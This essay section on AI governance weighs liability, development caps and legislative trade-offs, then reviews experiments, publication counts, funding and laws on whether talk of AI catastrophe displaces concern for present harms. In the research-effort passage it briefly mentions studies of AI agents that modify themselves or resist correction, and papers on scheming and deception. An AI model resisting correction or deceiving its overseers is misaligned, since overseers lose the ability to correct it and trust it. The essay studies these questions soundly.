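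**Liability** addresses a cause of both problems: developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they do (Kolt 2024). It also takes less of regulators' time, because victims bring the cases. But the two groups of victims need different reforms. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm needs cheap access to the company's records and an easier way to prove what went wrong. Victims of a catastrophe would need a defendant with enough insurance to pay them. A law could provide both, but the reforms might conflict if legislators capped developers' liability in exchange for compulsory insurance and applied the cap to ordinary claims too.

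**A development cap** would mainly help prevent catastrophe. The MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing models, so it would not stop a biased hiring tool or a program that makes fake nude images. A cap might still help indirectly, by giving courts and regulators time to catch up and by slowing the construction of data centres. Some critics of catastrophe talk might welcome that, since DAIR's statement also denied that the race towards ever larger systems was inevitable. Others would oppose a cap because it could leave the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies and governments.

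Governments face fewer budget trade-offs between the two aims than the argument suggests. A team of 50 specialists paid $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, a small sum for a rich country. Skilled people are scarcer. Investigating present harms may require an employment lawyer and investigating catastrophic risks a virologist, but both require engineers who can analyse a model in detail, and AI companies pay such people very well. An international cap would worsen the shortage because it would need inspectors, chip registries and years of diplomats' attention.

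Legislative time is the tightest limit, at least in the United States, where Congress may pass only one major AI law in several years. To pass it, legislators might trade away protections for people AI already harms. Companies might accept strict federal rules on catastrophic risk if Congress also overrode state laws on discrimination, fraud and deepfakes, and a legislator who cared only about preventing extinction might take that deal. Fiefia's division of labour, which leaves cross-border catastrophe to Washington and fraud and deepfakes to the states, would make the trade unnecessary, but it would also give the industry less reason to support the bill.

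## Whether attention to catastrophe displaces concern for present harms

Many critics believe that talk of catastrophe already draws attention away from the people AI harms today. Their claim covers public concern, research effort, money and legislation, and evidence about one of these does not show whether the claim holds for the others. For example, voters could worry about deepfakes as much as ever while foundations moved their grants from present harms to catastrophic risk.

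### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether attention to catastrophic AI risk displaces public concern for present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments with 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024. Half of the May participants were British, and all the other participants were American.

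Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks, and another only about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

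The table gives the average effect, in points, of reading about existential risks.

| What participants rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
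| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two effects in the top row and the +0.18 below them stayed statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. The headlines therefore made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not reliably change their view of immediate harms. In June, when participants rated all three kinds of outcome, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

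The −0.42 is the kind of effect critics predict, and it narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The June experiment did not reproduce it, although it was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one. Judging from its p-value, the June result is compatible with effects from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large immediate loss of concern is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans, but a small one remains possible.

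Some readers have drawn a much broader conclusion. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as showing it "simply is not true" that existential risks distract from immediate harms. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

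Five headlines cannot reproduce the effect of years of coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of news about extinction, so any concern this had already displaced would be missing from every group. The experiments also added headlines without removing any, whereas an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about a biased hiring tool. People who rate two harms separately can give both a high score, but a minister who can introduce only one bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

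### Other experiments on risk messages

No independent team appears to have repeated Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The closest work examines which messages move people, and its results suggest that catastrophe does poorly when it competes with other concerns for public attention.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Unlike separate ratings, this method forces people to choose. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

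Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They take extinction seriously and recommend campaigning on jobs and children because they expect this to create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. If campaigners followed this advice, concern about catastrophe would bring present harms more publicity. But campaigners might also use the cases of people already harmed to win support for a law that does little for those people.

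The test measured which messages people found compelling, but it did not require them to act, for example by signing a petition or calling a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at internet searches, which do record behavior. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Statement on AI Risk and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

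*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the messaging firm Engagious, found that people supported six AI policies, including incident reports, government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that many voters do not see concerns about catastrophe and present harms as competing, although it is easier to support a list of policies than to choose between them.

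Longer exposure might have a stronger effect than headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, and their estimates of existential risk rose after the talk. The attendees had chosen to come, and the survey had no comparison group and focused on existential risk, so it provides little evidence about whether their concern for other issues fell.

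Good news about AI may reduce support for regulation more than bad news about the distant future does. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which messages about AI's environmental benefits lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Short messages can evidently change people's views on policy. That makes it more informative that headlines about extinction had so little effect on views of immediate harms.

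### Research effort

If fear of extinction had taken over AI safety research, published papers should reflect it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed papers published up to 1 November 2023. They searched two large databases for work on AI whose title, abstract or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

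Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, reports that about two-thirds of 383 papers proposed or tested practical remedies and that only a "very small fraction" dealt explicitly with extinction. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that modify themselves or resist correction, and included the papers on extinction.

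AI safety in the peer-reviewed literature was therefore mostly ordinary engineering, which undermines the common picture of the field as a group of people worried about superintelligence. But the review's method favoured this result. Searching for "robust" turns up a lot of engineering, and the review left out online forums and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where much of the writing on extinction appears. It also ended only five months after the Statement on AI Risk, too early to include most research the statement might have inspired.

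Everyday engineering problems also differ from the harms that concern critics. A better method for classifying blurred photographs does not help someone whose loan application an algorithm wrongly rejected. Kasirzadeh warns that a focus on extinction becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research, but the review did not test whether this had happened.

A later count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, found a similar pattern at three leading machine-learning conferences. Its subject totals add up to 2,328 papers, including 657 on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, but only 34 on scheming and deception and three on biological risk. Safety's share of all papers rose quickly, especially between 2023 and 2024, so some other subject's share must have fallen. That subject could equally have been fairness or image recognition.

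In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied whether AI safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics, and 609 combined the two. Their main finding was that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

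The divide is real, since randomly pairing the same authors would keep only about half of collaborations within one community. But the figure overstates it. The calculation appears to leave out every author who had worked on both subjects, because excluding them makes the figure match the paper's separate results for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) exactly. These authors made up 51% of those with at least two papers, though some may have done little more than use a keyword from the other field and so may not connect the two communities.

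Roytburg and Miller also stress that cooperation between safety and ethics depends on a few people, because 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields run through the best-connected 1% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the structure of the whole network rather than the divide between the fields.

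Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship because they consider citations a noisier signal. A safety researcher who reads and cites work on fairness but never co-writes papers with fairness researchers would therefore count as separate from them. Both fields could also grow while remaining separate, so separation is not evidence that one has taken people or funds from the other.

Commercial interests may explain some of the neglect of present harms. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025) summarises a review of 9,439 papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The review found that only 4% examined the effects of AI systems in real use, which supports the project's own call for companies to disclose more. The full paper, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), points to obstacles unrelated to extinction.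 Outside researchers need better access to deployed systems and protection from being sued for studying them.

### Money

Nobody appears to have published a full count of AI funding by type of harm, so the evidence consists of individual cases. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects, but did not say over how long.

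The August grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, the larger grant to DAIR and the ten foundations' promise all came after the surge in news coverage of extinction in the spring of 2023, so the coverage did not end this funding. It may even have helped by making AI a more prominent cause. But social justice foundations are the least likely to switch to preventing extinction. A general science funder with a fixed AI budget would be a better test of whether attention to catastrophe displaces funding for present harms.

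Britain offers the clearest case of a public body narrowing its work. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement created a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse, so the institute set aside one present harm but took on others. It is unclear whether fear of catastrophe caused the change, which came three days after Vance's speech in Paris attacking AI regulation.

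Comparing budgets can wrongly suggest that spending on catastrophic risk displaced spending on present harms. Britain gave the institute's forerunner an initial £100 million in 2023, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, had about £17 million a year. But the commission's budget had been frozen since 2016, long before ministers took an interest in the risk of extinction.

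### Bills and laws

Laws on present harms far outnumber those on catastrophe. The CCIA counted 131 state AI laws for 2025, of which at most a handful concerned catastrophic risk, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A large total helps the association's case for Congress to override state laws. By the end of 2025, 28 states had laws on election deepfakes, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for such laws, whereas only three states have passed frontier AI laws. Congress passed a law against non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, in 2025, but has passed none on catastrophic AI risk.

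California has dealt with catastrophic and present harms in the same legislative sessions. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month. The following autumn he signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and a law to protect children from companion chatbots, but vetoed a bill on employers' use of automated decisions. His stated objection, to the bill's "unfocused notification requirements", was unrelated to catastrophic risk.

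International meetings give critics more support. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects linked to catastrophe, and the fourth covered harms to society such as unfairness and threats to democracy. The organisers said that other international forums and national governments were better placed to deal with those harms. The imbalance did not last, as later summits turned back towards access and growth.

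Counting laws is a crude way to measure displacement. It gives a narrow ban on fake election videos the same weight as a law that covers every employer in a state, and it misses bills that legislators never wrote because they were busy with something else. A deal in Congress that exchanged state protections for a federal law on catastrophic risk would be the clearest example of displacement, but Congress has not made one.

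### What would settle the question

On research, money and legislation, both sides have relied mostly on assertion and on totals that cannot show what would have happened without the talk of catastrophe. To test the claim about public concern properly, researchers could pay several thousand people to read a news digest for six months. Some digests would add stories about catastrophe, while others would replace stories about present harms with them. At the end, and again months later, participants would divide a fixed budget between preventing catastrophe and addressing present harms. If concern for present harms fell only among readers whose digests dropped those stories, editors' choices would matter more than the fear of extinction.

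Studying institutions requires a different method, because researchers cannot randomly assign legislatures to focus on extinction risk. They could instead classify every AI grant, bill and committee hearing since 2018 by the harm it addresses. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 sets of AI guidelines, offers a starting point because it sorted documents by whether they dealt with short-term problems, long-term ones or both. Researchers could then compare committees and funders that took up catastrophic risk in 2023 with similar ones that did not. If the first group's time and funding for present harms fell relative to the second's, critics would have good evidence of displacement. People from both camps should agree on the categories before the classification begins, because each camp has an interest in the result.
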